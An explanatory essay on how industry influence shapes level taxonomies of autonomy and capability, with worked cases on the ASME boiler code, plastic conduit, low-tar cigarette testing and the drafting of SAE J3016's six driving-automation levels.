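# How industry influence shapes taxonomies of AI autonomy and capability levels

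## Levels, thresholds and the bodies that write them

A level taxonomy sorts systems into named or numbered classes. Engineers have written them for cars, aircraft and medical robots, and researchers and companies now write them for artificial intelligence (AI). The best-known example is a list of six driving levels from SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers. At level 0 a person does all the driving, and at level 5 the car can drive itself wherever a person could.

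The class a product falls into can affect which rules apply to it, who is liable after an accident and whether a company may sell it. Companies that make the products often help write the definitions. Critics argue that the resulting taxonomies make some unsafe, partly automated designs look acceptable.

### Autonomy and capability

Capability is what a system can do, and autonomy is how much people let it do alone. The two are easy to confuse because people tend to give more capable systems more autonomy, but either can change without the other.

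AutoGen, a free software framework for building AI agents (programs in which a language model plans and acts toward a goal), has a setting that shows the difference between autonomy and capability. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes its three values. On "always", the agent asks a person for input after every step. On "terminate", it continues until a person tells it to stop, and on "never" it does not wait for anyone. Changing "always" to "never" makes the agent far more autonomous without making it more capable. Even on "always", the agent may continue after a delay when nobody answers if the developer has also switched on automatic replies.

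Cihon and colleagues define decision autonomy as "the ability of an AI system to implement decisions without human oversight". The European Union's AI Act is based on much the same idea. Some researchers use the term more loosely. They grade an AI system's "autonomy" by giving it tasks that take a person minutes, hours, days or months, which largely tests capability.

An autonomy level is a class defined by how a machine and a person divide the work and the responsibility. A capability threshold is a stated ability, or a proxy such as the amount of computing used in training, at which an AI model must meet further requirements. In practice, a maker can lower a product's autonomy level by requiring the user to supervise it, but someone has to test a model to learn what it can do.

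### From undersea robots to driving levels

Numbered levels of automation go back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The report covers remotely steered underwater vehicles with cameras and mechanical arms. Nobody at the time could build a robot to do such work unaided, so the useful question was how to divide it between a person at the surface and a computer.

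*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) reprints the most commonly cited summary of a ten-level scale of automation. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers the full set of options, at level 3 a short list, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes within a set time. From level 7 to level 9 the computer acts first. It always tells the person afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 the person has no part.

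The ten levels measure how much the computer may do without the operator's permission, not how well it does the job. The largest step may be from level 5, where nothing happens if a distracted operator fails to respond, to level 6, where silence counts as approval and the machine acts.

Many other lists followed. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided automation into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, carrying it out), so that a designer could automate each stage to a different degree. NASA engineers published an eight-level version in 2003. In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) gave NASA's levels names such as "task delegation" and "goal delegation" and used them to design control screens for a fleet of uncrewed naval boats. Two naval experts tried one screen built at level 4 and another at level 6, and had no clear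 preference. The team then mixed the levels: the system gathers and interprets information largely by itself, but a person must approve any safety-critical action. Two more experts evaluated that version. Only four experts took part, but the outcome fits the older criticism that one number seldom describes a whole system.

The naval scheme also shows how much a label depends on drafting. At its level 4, the person picks from tasks that the automation proposes, and if the person picks nothing in time, the automation proceeds with its own choice. Van Tuijn and colleagues class this as keeping the human "in the loop". On the 1978 scale, a machine that proceeds when the operator is silent is past the level at which it needs approval, and reasonable drafters could have drawn the line in either place.

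Sheridan came to regret how people used his scale, or at least to be puzzled by it. According to Shneiderman, he wrote in 2000 that readers had taken the level descriptions more seriously than anyone expected. *Unsafe At Any Level*, an opinion article by specialists in how people work with automation, quotes his 2018 explanation that levels were never intended as "a prescription for designing automation". He gave a key example of levels that do not suit their context: the driving categories that the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had adopted from SAE.

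Others also criticized levels of autonomy. A 2012 report by the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called them "unproductive" as the scientific basis for a development roadmap, according to Shneiderman. Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that models of levels should be the designer's main guide, drawing on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of industrial process control in which human factors models had done little to predict performance. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists further complaints from the same debate, including that levels don't identify who is responsible for what a system does.

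Shneiderman objects to a single scale that runs from human control to automation, because it suggests that a designer must give up some of one to get more of the other. He puts them on separate axes instead. An airbag has high automation and almost no human control, since a person has no time to act. A surgical robot can have a lot of both, because the automation steadies the cut while the surgeon decides where to make it. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) applies the same two axes to failures, which can come from too much automation with too little control or from the reverse.

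None of these criticisms depends on anyone having acted in bad faith. Sheridan and Verplank, for example, were not selling cars. A scale can mislead simply because people use it for a purpose its inventors did not intend, and any account of industry influence has to allow for that.

### How a standards committee works

University engineers wrote the 1978 scale, but committees at standards bodies write many of the commercially important lists. Standards bodies, such as SAE and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), produce technical documents that are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them.

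The members of ISO and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology, are national bodies, and companies have no vote. Under the current rules of ISO/IEC (2026), any national body may join a committee, either as a participating member with a duty to vote or as an observer. Participating members nominate experts to the working group that drafts the text, which is how a company's engineers usually come to take part in drafting. Each national body is responsible for taking account of all relevant interests in its own country.

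Under SAE's *Technical Committee Guidelines* (1998), since replaced, committee chairs appointed members for their individual qualifications, with some regard to a balance of viewpoints. Members acted as individuals, not as representatives of their employers, and SAE barred company letterhead from committee correspondence.

The letterhead rule leaves open who pays for the time. Mobility Engineering's *SAE Standards News* (2021) puts the number of engineers who contribute to SAE standards at nearly 26,000, "mostly volunteers". SAE does not pay these volunteers, so a working engineer's hours and travel are probably funded by an employer with an interest in the subject. In a notice in SAE International's *SAE Update* (2024), a committee on tubing and fittings for air brakes sought academics, regulators, laboratory staff, or people whose participation no other interest was sponsoring, which suggests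 that it had too few unsponsored members. Thiele (2023) made the recruiting pitch to industry candidly in *Join a Battery Technology Standards Committee Today, Help Shape Mobility's Tomorrow*, writing that "The only thing more important than using a standard is creating one."

Committees aim for consensus, which ISO/IEC define as general agreement, without sustained opposition on matters of substance from any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus need not be unanimous. An objector has a right to be heard and may appeal, but has no veto. The committee's leaders decide, case by case, which interests count as concerned and whether consensus exists.

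A draft international standard later goes to a formal vote. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If only 20 participating members vote, 14 for and 6 against, the draft meets the first requirement with 70% in favour but fails the second with 30% against. But every national body may vote at this stage, including those that took no part in the committee. If ten of those bodies also vote yes, the votes against fall to 6 out of 30, or 20%, and the draft passes. Abstentions and votes against without technical comments are not counted.

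Under SAE's 1998 rules, a committee was to seek unanimity where possible. Otherwise, 66% of the members who voted yes or no had to approve, and the committee had to send the supervising council the dissenting views and its reasons for rejecting them.

ISO working groups settle much of a standard's wording before anyone votes on it. Standards Norway (2024) tells delegates in its course material that these groups always decide by consensus and hold no votes. An expert who brings a prepared draft and attends every meeting can therefore influence a definition far more than a count of national votes would suggest.

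The standards that come out of this process are not binding by themselves, unlike regulations, which governments issue under law and companies risk penalties for ignoring. SAE prints on its reports that their use is "entirely voluntary", and in the driving levels it adds that the document imposes no requirements.

However, a legislature can turn a voluntary definition into law years after a committee drafted it in good faith, and standards bodies know this. In the cover notice on *Recommended practices for standardization by national bodies of ISO and IEC* (2018), a draft sent out for voting, ISO and IEC ask reviewers to bear in mind that national regulations may one day refer to such texts. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade also gives international standards a special status, and governments are generally expected to start from them when they write technical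 rules.

### The argument in five premises

Industry influence is any effect that companies with a stake in a text have on it, whether or not it harms the public. Capture is influence that turns a rule or standard away from the public interest and toward the interests of the companies it concerns. If an engineer from a brake manufacturer tells a committee that a proposed tolerance is impossible to measure, and the committee corrects it, that influence leaves everyone better off. It would be capture if the engineer persuaded the committee to drop a useful safety test because the company's product would fail it, though the minutes of the two meetings might look much alike.

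The argument against industry-written taxonomies runs as follows:

1. Companies with a stake in the result write much of the text.
2. The choices in the text distribute cost and liability. Where one class ends and the next begins can settle who must watch the machine, who must take over when it fails, and who pays if nobody does.
3. Those choices serve the writers more than they serve the public.
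4. Law and customers treat a category as approval. Whatever disclaimer the document carries, a product that fits a recognised class looks like an accepted kind of product.
5. Some of the categories describe unsafe designs. The usual suspect is the intermediate level, at which the machine does most of the task and a person must supervise it or take over.

Conclusion: without safeguards, the taxonomy legitimizes those designs.

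For cars, *Unsafe At Any Level* makes much of this case. The article appeared after six fatal accidents involving automated vehicles, to which the makers' standard response was that the driver should have been paying attention. It traces the accidents to what researchers call leftover allocation, in which designers automate whatever the technology permits and assume that a person will do the rest. It argues that the driving levels make these leftover tasks look like a complete and workable job. It also criticises NHTSA for adopting the levels and allowing cars built this way. It does not discuss who drafted the levels or what they stood to gain, so the claims about authorship and motive need separate evidence.

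If buyers and regulators treat a category as approval, and that same category covers unsafe designs, the taxonomy legitimizes those designs no matter who wrote it. A disinterested committee could do the same damage unintentionally. A category that everyone recognises as unsafe would not have this effect. Authorship and motive would explain how the category got into the text and why it stays there after accidents. Changing who sits on the committee should help if self-interested drafting is the cause. But if the harm comes only from how people read the categories, a better-balanced committee could publish the same list with the same effect, and the remedy would have to lie in what companies must prove before claiming a level for a product.

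## How industry influence on a standard can be proved

Most technical committees include engineers from the companies that make the product, because those companies employ most of the people who understand it. A membership list full of company names is therefore weak evidence of capture. According to a summary by Obelis, a regulatory consultancy, the European Union's highest court similarly held in 2022 that the tobacco industry's involvement at ISO does not in itself invalidate the resulting standards.

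Stronger evidence would answer four questions:

1. What did the company want? Nearly every firm gains or loses something from a standard, so letters, memos and sworn testimony count for much more than a guess about its interests.
2. What alternative was available? If only one text was workable, the company's preference made no difference.
3. What did the company do? Committees exist so that people can attend and argue from accurate data. Hiding an interest or shutting out other experts is different.
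4. Did the text change as a result? A company can push hard and fail, or get wording that the committee would have chosen anyway.

Good answers to all four questions prove influence. Proving capture also requires showing that the alternative was better for the public, which is often harder.

The records on standards for boiler controls, electrical conduit and cigarettes are good enough to try to prove industry influence. In each case, much of the evidence is public only because of a lawsuit or a Senate hearing.

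### A letter about the boiler code

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a nonprofit professional society, publishes a boiler code that 46 US states had adopted by the early 1980s. Under the code, a heating boiler must have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water drops to the lowest visible part of the gauge glass. Without one, a boiler can run dry and explode.

McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In the mid-1960s a newcomer, Hydrolevel, began selling a version with a time delay, and in early 1971 it won over an important McDonnell & Miller customer, Brooklyn Union Gas. The US Supreme Court described McDonnell & Miller's response in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982). John James, a McDonnell & Miller vice president, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part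 of the code. He and other company officials met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin. James and Hardin then drafted a letter asking ASME whether a cut-off with a time delay met the code, and worded it to draw a negative answer.

Another McDonnell & Miller executive sent the letter. ASME's staff routinely forwarded such questions to the subcommittee chairman, so Hardin answered an inquiry he had helped write. He treated the reply as "unofficial", which let him avoid showing it to the rest of the subcommittee. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it and mailed it on the society's stationery. It warned that with a delay there was no assurance that the water would stay above a dangerous level. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

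An obvious alternative reading of the code allowed a delay, because a device mounted high enough can wait a little and still stop the fuel in time. ASME's committee accepted this in June 1972, when it wrote to Hydrolevel that the code was not meant to prohibit delays. But customers remained wary, and before the trial Hydrolevel sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

This case answers all four questions unusually well, although nobody changed the code's wording. James and Hardin only had to change its official interpretation. A search for influence on a level taxonomy therefore needs to cover the guidance and the replies to inquiries as well as the definitions.

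The case also shows how little an organisation may learn by investigating itself. After the *Wall Street Journal* wrote about Hydrolevel's troubles in 1974, an ASME committee investigated and concluded that all the society's officials had acted properly. It never discovered that James had helped write the original inquiry. His role became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in March 1975.

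The Supreme Court held ASME itself liable under antitrust law. A standards body must answer for volunteers who act with "apparent authority", meaning that outsiders reasonably believe they speak for it. ASME's liability did not depend on whether it had approved the scheme or gained from it. Justice Blackmun reasoned that only ASME could take systematic steps against such abuse, and that requiring its approval for liability would reward it for not looking for abuse. The Court noted that the case did not involve a good-faith interpretation reasonably supported by safety considerations.

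Five justices joined that reasoning, a sixth agreed only with the result, and three dissented. Justice Powell, writing for the dissenters, pointed out that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone. One fraudulent answer had exposed a nonprofit society to triple damages, although it had gained nothing from the fraud. This is a fair worry, since a body that fears ruin over one bad reply may stop answering inquiries. But ASME could have had a second person check the replies, which is a reasonable precaution when a reply can put a company out of business.

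### A vote on plastic conduit

Conduit is the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls and floors. In the late 1970s the National Electrical Code allowed steel conduit but not the plastic kind that a company called Carlon wanted to sell. A private body, the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), revises the code every three years, and many state and local governments adopt it as law. In 1978 Carlon proposed adding its product to the code. The specialist panel in charge first rejected the proposal, then approved it in December 1979. Carlon then needed only a simple majority of the members at the NFPA's 1980 annual meeting.

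The US Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) (Indian Head was Carlon's parent company) describes how Allied Tube & Conduit, the largest US producer of steel conduit, responded by agreeing with other steel companies and sales agents to pack the meeting with new members whose only function was to vote no. Allied paid the dues and expenses of 155 people, according to the *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*, which the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission submitted to the appeals court.

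Allied did not dispute any of this. According to the transcript of oral argument in the US Supreme Court case *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation v. Indian Head, Inc* (1988), Allied's lawyer mentioned that the 155 included the wife of a sales director, and put the whole steel group at 230 votes. Carlon lost the vote by 394 to 390, and would have won if five of the recruits had stayed at home.

A jury awarded Carlon $3.8 million in damages, which antitrust law triples. It found that the packing had "subverted" NFPA's consensus process, even though Allied had broken none of the association's rules, which let anyone who had been a member for 30 days vote.

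Allied's main defence was the Noerr doctrine, which makes companies immune from antitrust law when they try to persuade the government to act against their competitors, even if their methods are underhanded. Allied argued that lobbying NFPA amounted to lobbying governments, since so many of them copied the code into law. The trial judge agreed, but the appeals court did not, and the Supreme Court ruled against Allied by seven to two.

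The majority refused to treat NFPA as a kind of legislature, because it was a private association whose members included companies with economic reasons to restrain competition. A company that has an economic interest and exercises decision-making power in such a body has no Noerr immunity for the harm the standard does by its own force in the market. Allied's compliance with NFPA's rules did not protect it from liability because, in the Court's view, an association cannot make anticompetitive conduct valid by adopting rules that lack adequate safeguards.

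Persuasion remained legal after the case. The US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission wrote that presenting accurate technical information about a competitor's safety problems would generally be lawful. Carlon's lawyer went further and told the justices that steel makers could have jointly published a pamphlet against plastic conduit.

It is less clear that the public lost anything. The lower courts found there was scientific evidence that the plastic was hazardous in a fire, and Justice Scalia noted the jury's finding that the steel companies really believed it was unsafe. Carlon appealed within NFPA and lost. Allied's lawyer said the directors still had doubts about safety when they turned down a final request for an interim amendment. In 1984 the code allowed the conduit, but only in buildings of up to three storeys. The specialists had already approved the change, and the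 packed vote probably delayed it by about three years. That is clear evidence of influence, but whether it was also capture depends on how dangerous the conduit was in taller buildings.

The boiler and conduit cases concern product approval, but a level taxonomy usually only classifies products. The SAE driving levels, for example, put a car in a class without banning it. McDonnell & Miller and Allied also each used a standard to keep out a competitor, which then had a reason to sue and the legal power to obtain evidence. If companies write a taxonomy that accommodates their own products, there may be no excluded competitor, and the people it harms may never learn how the committee chose its wording. A lack of court records about a taxonomy is therefore poor evidence that nobody captured it.

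Two lessons do carry over. Following a committee's rules does not show that the outcome was fair. A voluntary standard can also affect a market without being adopted into law. Carlon claimed damages only for losses from the market's own response to the code, such as lost sales in states that had not adopted it.

### Low-tar cigarettes

Low-tar cigarettes are a closer parallel to an unsafe intermediate level. They looked like a step between ordinary smoking and quitting, and the numbers from a standard test made this believable.

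In the test, a machine smokes the cigarette in puffs of fixed volume and duration, and a laboratory measures the tar and nicotine in the smoke. In the late 1960s manufacturers began to put tiny ventilation holes in filters. When the machine puffs, air enters through the holes, dilutes the smoke and lowers the reading. But people who want their usual dose of nicotine can block the holes with their lips, take larger puffs or smoke more cigarettes. The reading is accurate only for someone who smokes the way the machine does, much as a partly automated car is safe only with a driver who stays attentive.

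Settlements of US lawsuits made the tobacco companies' internal documents public, so there is good evidence of what the companies wanted and did. The ISO committee on tobacco took its methods largely from CORESTA, a research organisation that industry chemists had started in 1955. In 1993 a Philip Morris employee estimated that about 80% of the ISO committee came from the industry, and advised colleagues to do the technical work inside CORESTA and then get ISO to endorse it. Of the 52 people at the committee's 1995 plenary meeting, only seven said they represented a national standards body. A year later some government laboratories wanted a larger role. CORESTA's solution was to settle the methods for hand-rolled cigarettes first and then invite outsiders to help validate them.

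The most damaging document is a later memo in which a Philip Morris manager described the company's strategy for a European limit of 15 mg of tar per cigarette, adopted in 1990. The company had expected the limit since 1988. Testing methods differed between countries, so a team covering 23 markets spent three years standardising them. The new ISO method gave readings about 1 mg lower for cigarettes near the limit. This brought Marlboro from about 15.5 mg to about 14.5 mg, under the limit, without any change to the product, as the manager pointed out.

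*The Development and Significance of Standards for Smoking-Machine Methodology* (Baker, 2014) disputes that the industry imposed the smoking-machine test. A tobacco research institute published the paper, but several of its points are strong. A US government agency, the Federal Trade Commission, set the first standard in 1966, and CORESTA followed with a similar method in 1969. Tar readings from the national methods differed by about 10%, and ISO harmonised the methods in 1991 after many comparisons between laboratories. Nobody intended the results to predict what a person inhales. Public health scientists had also been calling for lower-tar cigarettes since the 1950s.

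Baker's account and the Philip Morris memo are compatible. Harmonising measurements is normal work for a standards committee, and a shift of 1 mg is well within the old differences between countries. The minutes alone would probably have raised no suspicion. Only the memo shows that a company wanted the change to get an existing product under a legal limit.

The test's origin limits what one can blame on the industry. The Federal Trade Commission chose its method before ventilated filters were common, so leaving the holes open was probably not a trick at first. It became a serious flaw when manufacturers redesigned the cigarette. By then they dominated the committee that could have changed the test, so they probably kept the flaw in place, but the evidence for this is less direct than for the 1 mg.

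The companies knew about the flaw. In the early 1980s British American Tobacco was selling a brand called Barclay as a 1 mg cigarette because of air channels along the filter. It delivered 5 mg when the channels were blocked. Philip Morris objected that the standard test was unsuitable for such a filter. British American Tobacco replied that people got more from every ventilated cigarette than the machine did, and that Barclay differed only in degree. The two companies argued at a series of ISO meetings and settled the dispute in 1989. They agreed that CORESTA would develop a new method for cigarettes with channels and that the measurement of conventional ones would stay the same.

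So the test could be revised when a competitor's sales were at stake. A better general test was also possible, since Canada's federal government and British Columbia modified the ISO method to include more intense smoking. Machine tests still cannot measure what individual smokers inhale, but covering the filter holes makes a large difference to the results. DutchNews.nl (2022) reported that when the Dutch public health institute covered them, tar reached up to 26 times the official norm.

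Companies chose the label "light" cigarette, which the ISO standard did not define, and used the machine readings to support it. Governments gave the readings authority. According to *The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco*, public health authorities in Australia published machine-measured tar levels from 1967, and the figures stayed on packets until 2006.

Harris, Thun and colleagues (2004), in *Cigarette tar yields in relation to mortality from lung cancer*, tested whether the classes were related to smokers' risk of dying from lung cancer. They followed 364,239 men and 576,535 women in the United States for six years from 1982, and grouped the smokers by their brand's official tar rating. The ratings came from the Federal Trade Commission's test, which closely resembles ISO's. The table gives the risk of dying from lung cancer relative to smokers of medium-tar brands, with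 95% confidence intervals.

| Tar rating of the brand | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Very low (7 mg or less) | 1.17 (0.95 to 1.45) | 0.98 (0.80 to 1.21) |
| Low (8 to 14 mg) | 1.02 (0.90 to 1.16) | 0.95 (0.82 to 1.11) |
| Medium (15 to 21 mg) | 1 | 1 |
| High, unfiltered (22 mg or more) | 1.44 (1.20 to 1.73) | 1.64 (1.26 to 2.15) |

Smokers of low-tar and very-low-tar brands had no detectable advantage over smokers of medium-tar brands. Men who had quit by age 35, however, had about 6% of the risk of men who smoked medium-tar cigarettes, and women about 9%.

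The study recorded people's choice of cigarette only at the start. But smokers of the lower-tar brands were more likely to quit later, which would have made those brands look safer than they were. The study also could not test what happens to people who smoke only low-tar brands from adolescence.

Earlier studies had often been more encouraging. Thun and Burns note in *Health impact of "reduced yield" cigarettes* that some found a lower risk of lung cancer, though not of other diseases, among smokers of "reduced yield" brands. The table suggests why, since unfiltered cigarettes really were worse, and a study that compared them with all other cigarettes would find that the others carried less risk and might credit this to low tar.

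The usual explanation for the missing benefit is that smokers compensate. *Cellular effects of smoke from "safer" cigarettes* cites studies from 1982 and 1983 in which smokers made up almost completely for the lost nicotine, and possibly for the tar. Baker argues that compensation is only partial in the short term, but Harris and colleagues found no reduction in lung cancer deaths.

European law still relies on the ISO method. In 2018, a Dutch anti-smoking foundation asked the national authority to check that filter cigarettes complied with EU limits, and went to court when the authority refused. The Court of Justice of the European Union said in *Filter cigarettes* (2022) that the method is valid and binds manufacturers, but not the general public, because the EU had not published it in its Official Journal. A Rotterdam court then concluded that there was no guarantee that cigarettes on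 sale met the limits, as DutchNews.nl (2022) reported. The case returned to the EU court, which said in *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026) that individuals must be able to consult the standards cited in a health directive like the one that sets these limits. According to Eunews (2026), the ISO method remains the mandatory reference as long as they can.

### The case for industry authorship

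Despite these cases, there are good reasons to let industry write standards. ASME's boiler code ran to about 18,000 pages, and a government that wanted to write its own would have to hire many of the same engineers. Manufacturers also know which requirements a factory can meet and which measurements different laboratories can reproduce.

Private committees can also be quick. NFPA revises its code every three years and ASME's volunteers answered thousands of questions a year, a pace few legislatures could match. States also use the standards they write. Allied's lawyer told the Supreme Court that 26 states had adopted the electrical code word for word and 19 more with amendments. The US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission argued against Allied but accepted that private standards can promote competition and help consumers.

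The boiler case barely weakens this defence, because nobody complained that the rule on fuel cut-offs was bad. The trouble came from letting one person interpret the rule without a check, and the full committee later gave a better answer.

The argument for using industry's knowledge also holds in the conduit case, as long as it covers only the specialists, whose panel had reviewed and approved a product from one of Allied's competitors. It doesn't justify including Allied's recruits, because they contributed votes but no expertise.

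The defence fails for cigarettes, where the problem was how the test was drafted. The companies knew more than anyone about how people smoke, and they left that knowledge out of the test. Government laboratories could have supplied some of the missing expertise, but CORESTA planned to bring them in only after it had settled the method. Wide adoption, usually an advantage, made the damage worse, because each authority that printed the test results gave smokers another reason to trust them.

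## How the six levels of driving automation were written

The six driving levels come from a document called J3016, which SAE International first published in January 2014. There is less evidence about who influenced J3016 than there is in the cigarette and conduit cases. Most of the evidence comes from the text itself, interviews with a chair of the drafting group and a letter from the carmakers' trade association. But SAE openly says it took most of the levels from a German government institute.

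SAE formed a committee on automated driving in 2011. Smith wrote in *SAE Levels of Driving Automation* that he served on it "along with experts from industry and government" and described the first version as a 12-page report. SAE International's *J3016* (2016) kept the original level names, numbers and functional distinctions, and added explanations and examples. SAE and ISO finished a joint edition in April 2021, by which time the text had grown to 41 pages (SAE International, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, 2021).

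### Who drives, who watches and who takes over

J3016 calls the moment-to-moment work of driving the "dynamic driving task". This includes steering, accelerating, braking, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling, but not deciding where and when to travel.

The fallback is the response when the system fails or the car leaves the conditions the system can handle. A person resumes driving, or either the person or the system brings the car to a stable stop, which SAE calls a minimal risk condition. Pulling onto the shoulder with the hazard lights on is a typical example.

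The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the maker intends a feature to work, such as certain roads, speeds, weather or times of day. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. The maker chooses these limits, and SAE acknowledges in a footnote that the choice may reflect revenue and risk management as well as technology.

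A level describes a feature, not a whole car. The same car could have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 highway assistant, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking. The table shows how the 2021 edition divides the work while a feature is switched on.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who performs the fallback | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
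| 0: No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | Driver does one, system does the other | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2: Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3: Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person who is ready to take over | Limited conditions |
| 4: High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
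| 5: Full driving automation | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could reasonably drive |

Automatic emergency braking does not raise a car above Level 0, because it intervenes only for a moment and the driver's job stays the same.

The most important boundary is between Level 2 and Level 3. A Level 2 feature can steer and control speed at the same time, but it cannot recognise some hazards, so the driver has to watch the road throughout and correct it immediately. General Motors' Super Cruise is hands-free but still Level 2, and it uses a camera to check that the driver is paying attention.

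At Level 3 the person may stop watching the road but must respond when the system signals them to take over. SAE compares this to hearing a fire alarm or a ringing telephone, which people can do without monitoring it. After the signal, the system must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds. The person must also notice an obvious fault, such as a burst tyre, even if the system gives no warning.

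At Level 4 nobody has to respond, because the system can always bring the car to a safe stop by itself. If it can do so only when the road has an empty shoulder, the feature is still Level 3. Level 5 removes the limits on driving conditions, although the car may stop and wait in a blizzard that a human couldn't drive through.

Critics worry about the intermediate levels, 2 and 3. SAE defines the person's role in both precisely, but defining a role does not establish that people can perform it reliably.

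### Two government lists that came first

*Rechtsfolgen zunehmender Fahrzeugautomatisierung* (Gasser, Arzt and colleagues, 2012) had already defined most of these classes for Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt). The institute wanted to know whether German law allowed each degree of automation and who would be liable for accidents. Its project group of 15 first had to define the degrees, and it settled on five: driver only, assisted, partial automation, high automation and full automation.

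The group compared partial, high and full automation by imagining how a motorway system of each type would handle two hazards. In the first, the vehicle ahead loses its load. The partially automated system does not detect this in time, so the driver has to intervene, while the highly and fully automated systems respond by themselves. In the second, the lane ends at roadworks. The partially automated system does not detect this either. The highly automated system does and gives the driver enough time to take over, while the fully automated system handles it alone.

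Partial automation was compatible with the German road traffic code because the driver kept watching and could always take control, but high and full automation were incompatible because a driver who relied on the system would breach the duty to pay attention. The report's English translation, *Legal consequences of an increase in vehicle automation*, explains that an international steering regulation also required automatic steering to switch off at little more than 10 km/h, so a carmaker could not have sold even the imagined partially automated motorway assistant until the rule changed.

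BASt had therefore defined categories of products that were not yet legal on the motorway, and anyone who read the whole report would have understood that the categories did not imply approval.

In the United States, NHTSA's *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles* set out five levels in 2013, numbered 0 to 4. At Level 2, drivers could take their hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals at the same time, but the system could return control without warning. At Level 3, they did not have to watch the road constantly and would get a "sufficiently comfortable transition time" before taking over. In a press release, NHTSA gave Google's car as an example of Level 3. A Level 4 vehicle would drive the entire trip, with no one expected to be available to take over.

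The three lists match only approximately:

| BASt | NHTSA | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Driver only | Level 0 | Level 0: No driving automation |
| Assisted | Level 1 | Level 1: Driver assistance |
| Partial automation | Level 2 | Level 2: Partial driving automation |
| High automation | Level 3 | Level 3: Conditional driving automation |
| Full automation | No exact match | Level 4: High driving automation |
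| None | Level 4 | Level 5: Full driving automation |

"High automation" is Level 3 in the German scheme and Level 4 in SAE's. NHTSA counted electronic stability control and automatic braking as Level 1, but SAE excludes both from its definition of driving automation.

Like BASt, NHTSA kept its categories separate from approval. In the same policy statement, it advised states not to let the public use self-driving vehicles (Levels 3 and 4) except for testing. It said the technology had not yet been shown to be safe enough for general use.

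### What SAE kept and changed

SAE explains in section 8.14 of J3016 how it drew on BASt's work. After reviewing the German report and talking to the institute, the task force "largely adopted the BASt levels". It added a sixth level, renamed some of the others, defined supporting terms such as "dynamic driving task" and wrote explanations and examples. The international carmakers' association, OICA, later also adopted the BASt levels and added a sixth to match SAE's.

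The extra level covered automation that Gasser and colleagues had deliberately left out of the German list. They wrote that automation could go further, to door-to-door taxis and cars with nobody inside.

Adding Level 5 also narrowed the meaning of "full" automation. Under BASt's definitions, a car that drove itself only on motorways could count as fully automated if it stopped safely whenever the driver failed to take over. SAE calls the same feature "high" automation and reserves "full" for a car with no such limits. It tells readers not to describe a low-speed shuttle in a city centre as fully automated. The committee would probably have kept BASt's term if it had only wanted to help companies advertise.

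What SAE left out of J3016 may matter more than what it included. BASt used its definitions to examine what the law allowed, and NHTSA published its levels with advice on who should be allowed to use automated vehicles. J3016 does neither. NHTSA also assigned responsibility for safe operation to the driver at Level 2 and to the automated system alone at Level 4. SAE describes who performs each part of the driving and specifies that these roles are technical, not legal.

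BASt's group considered what would happen if drivers trusted a partially automated system too much. It concluded that a maker should first use any available design measures to prevent this, and rely on shaping users' expectations only if there are none. By contrast, SAE's J3016 does not make driver monitoring a condition of Level 2 or 3, though it observes that monitoring is mainly useful at those levels, as a precaution against misuse and complacency. A feature can therefore be classed as Level 2 whether it has a good driver-monitoring camera or none.

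### What the drafting principles favour

J3016 lists six guiding principles. The text should be "descriptive and informative rather than normative", define things by function, be consistent with current industry practice, follow earlier work where practicable, be useful across disciplines, and be clear.

A descriptive taxonomy classifies products without judging them. This suits manufacturers, because no product can fail to comply with it. SAE says nobody should conclude that a feature is "non-compliant" or "unsafe" if it does not meet the definition of Level 4. For the same reason, a feature that meets the definition is not necessarily safe.

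Keeping the levels descriptive helps regulators as well as manufacturers, because regulators can use the terms without accepting a committee's opinion of what is safe. Companies that disagree about safety can also still agree on definitions. A committee that had to decide how well a Level 3 system must perform might still be arguing. But the public is harmed if buyers or legislators later treat a level as approval, and the principle that levels only describe systems gives the committee a reason not to prevent this by adding safety conditions.

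The requirement to be "consistent with current industry practice" favours companies more directly. If carmakers are already building a type of feature, the taxonomy should cover it, whatever safety researchers think of the design. Some requirement like this is hard to avoid, since engineers would ignore definitions that did not fit their products. But the principle gives no comparable weight to evidence about how people use those products. The committee could just as easily have written a principle such as "be consistent with what drivers can reliably do", which might have led it to attach warnings or conditions to the intermediate levels.

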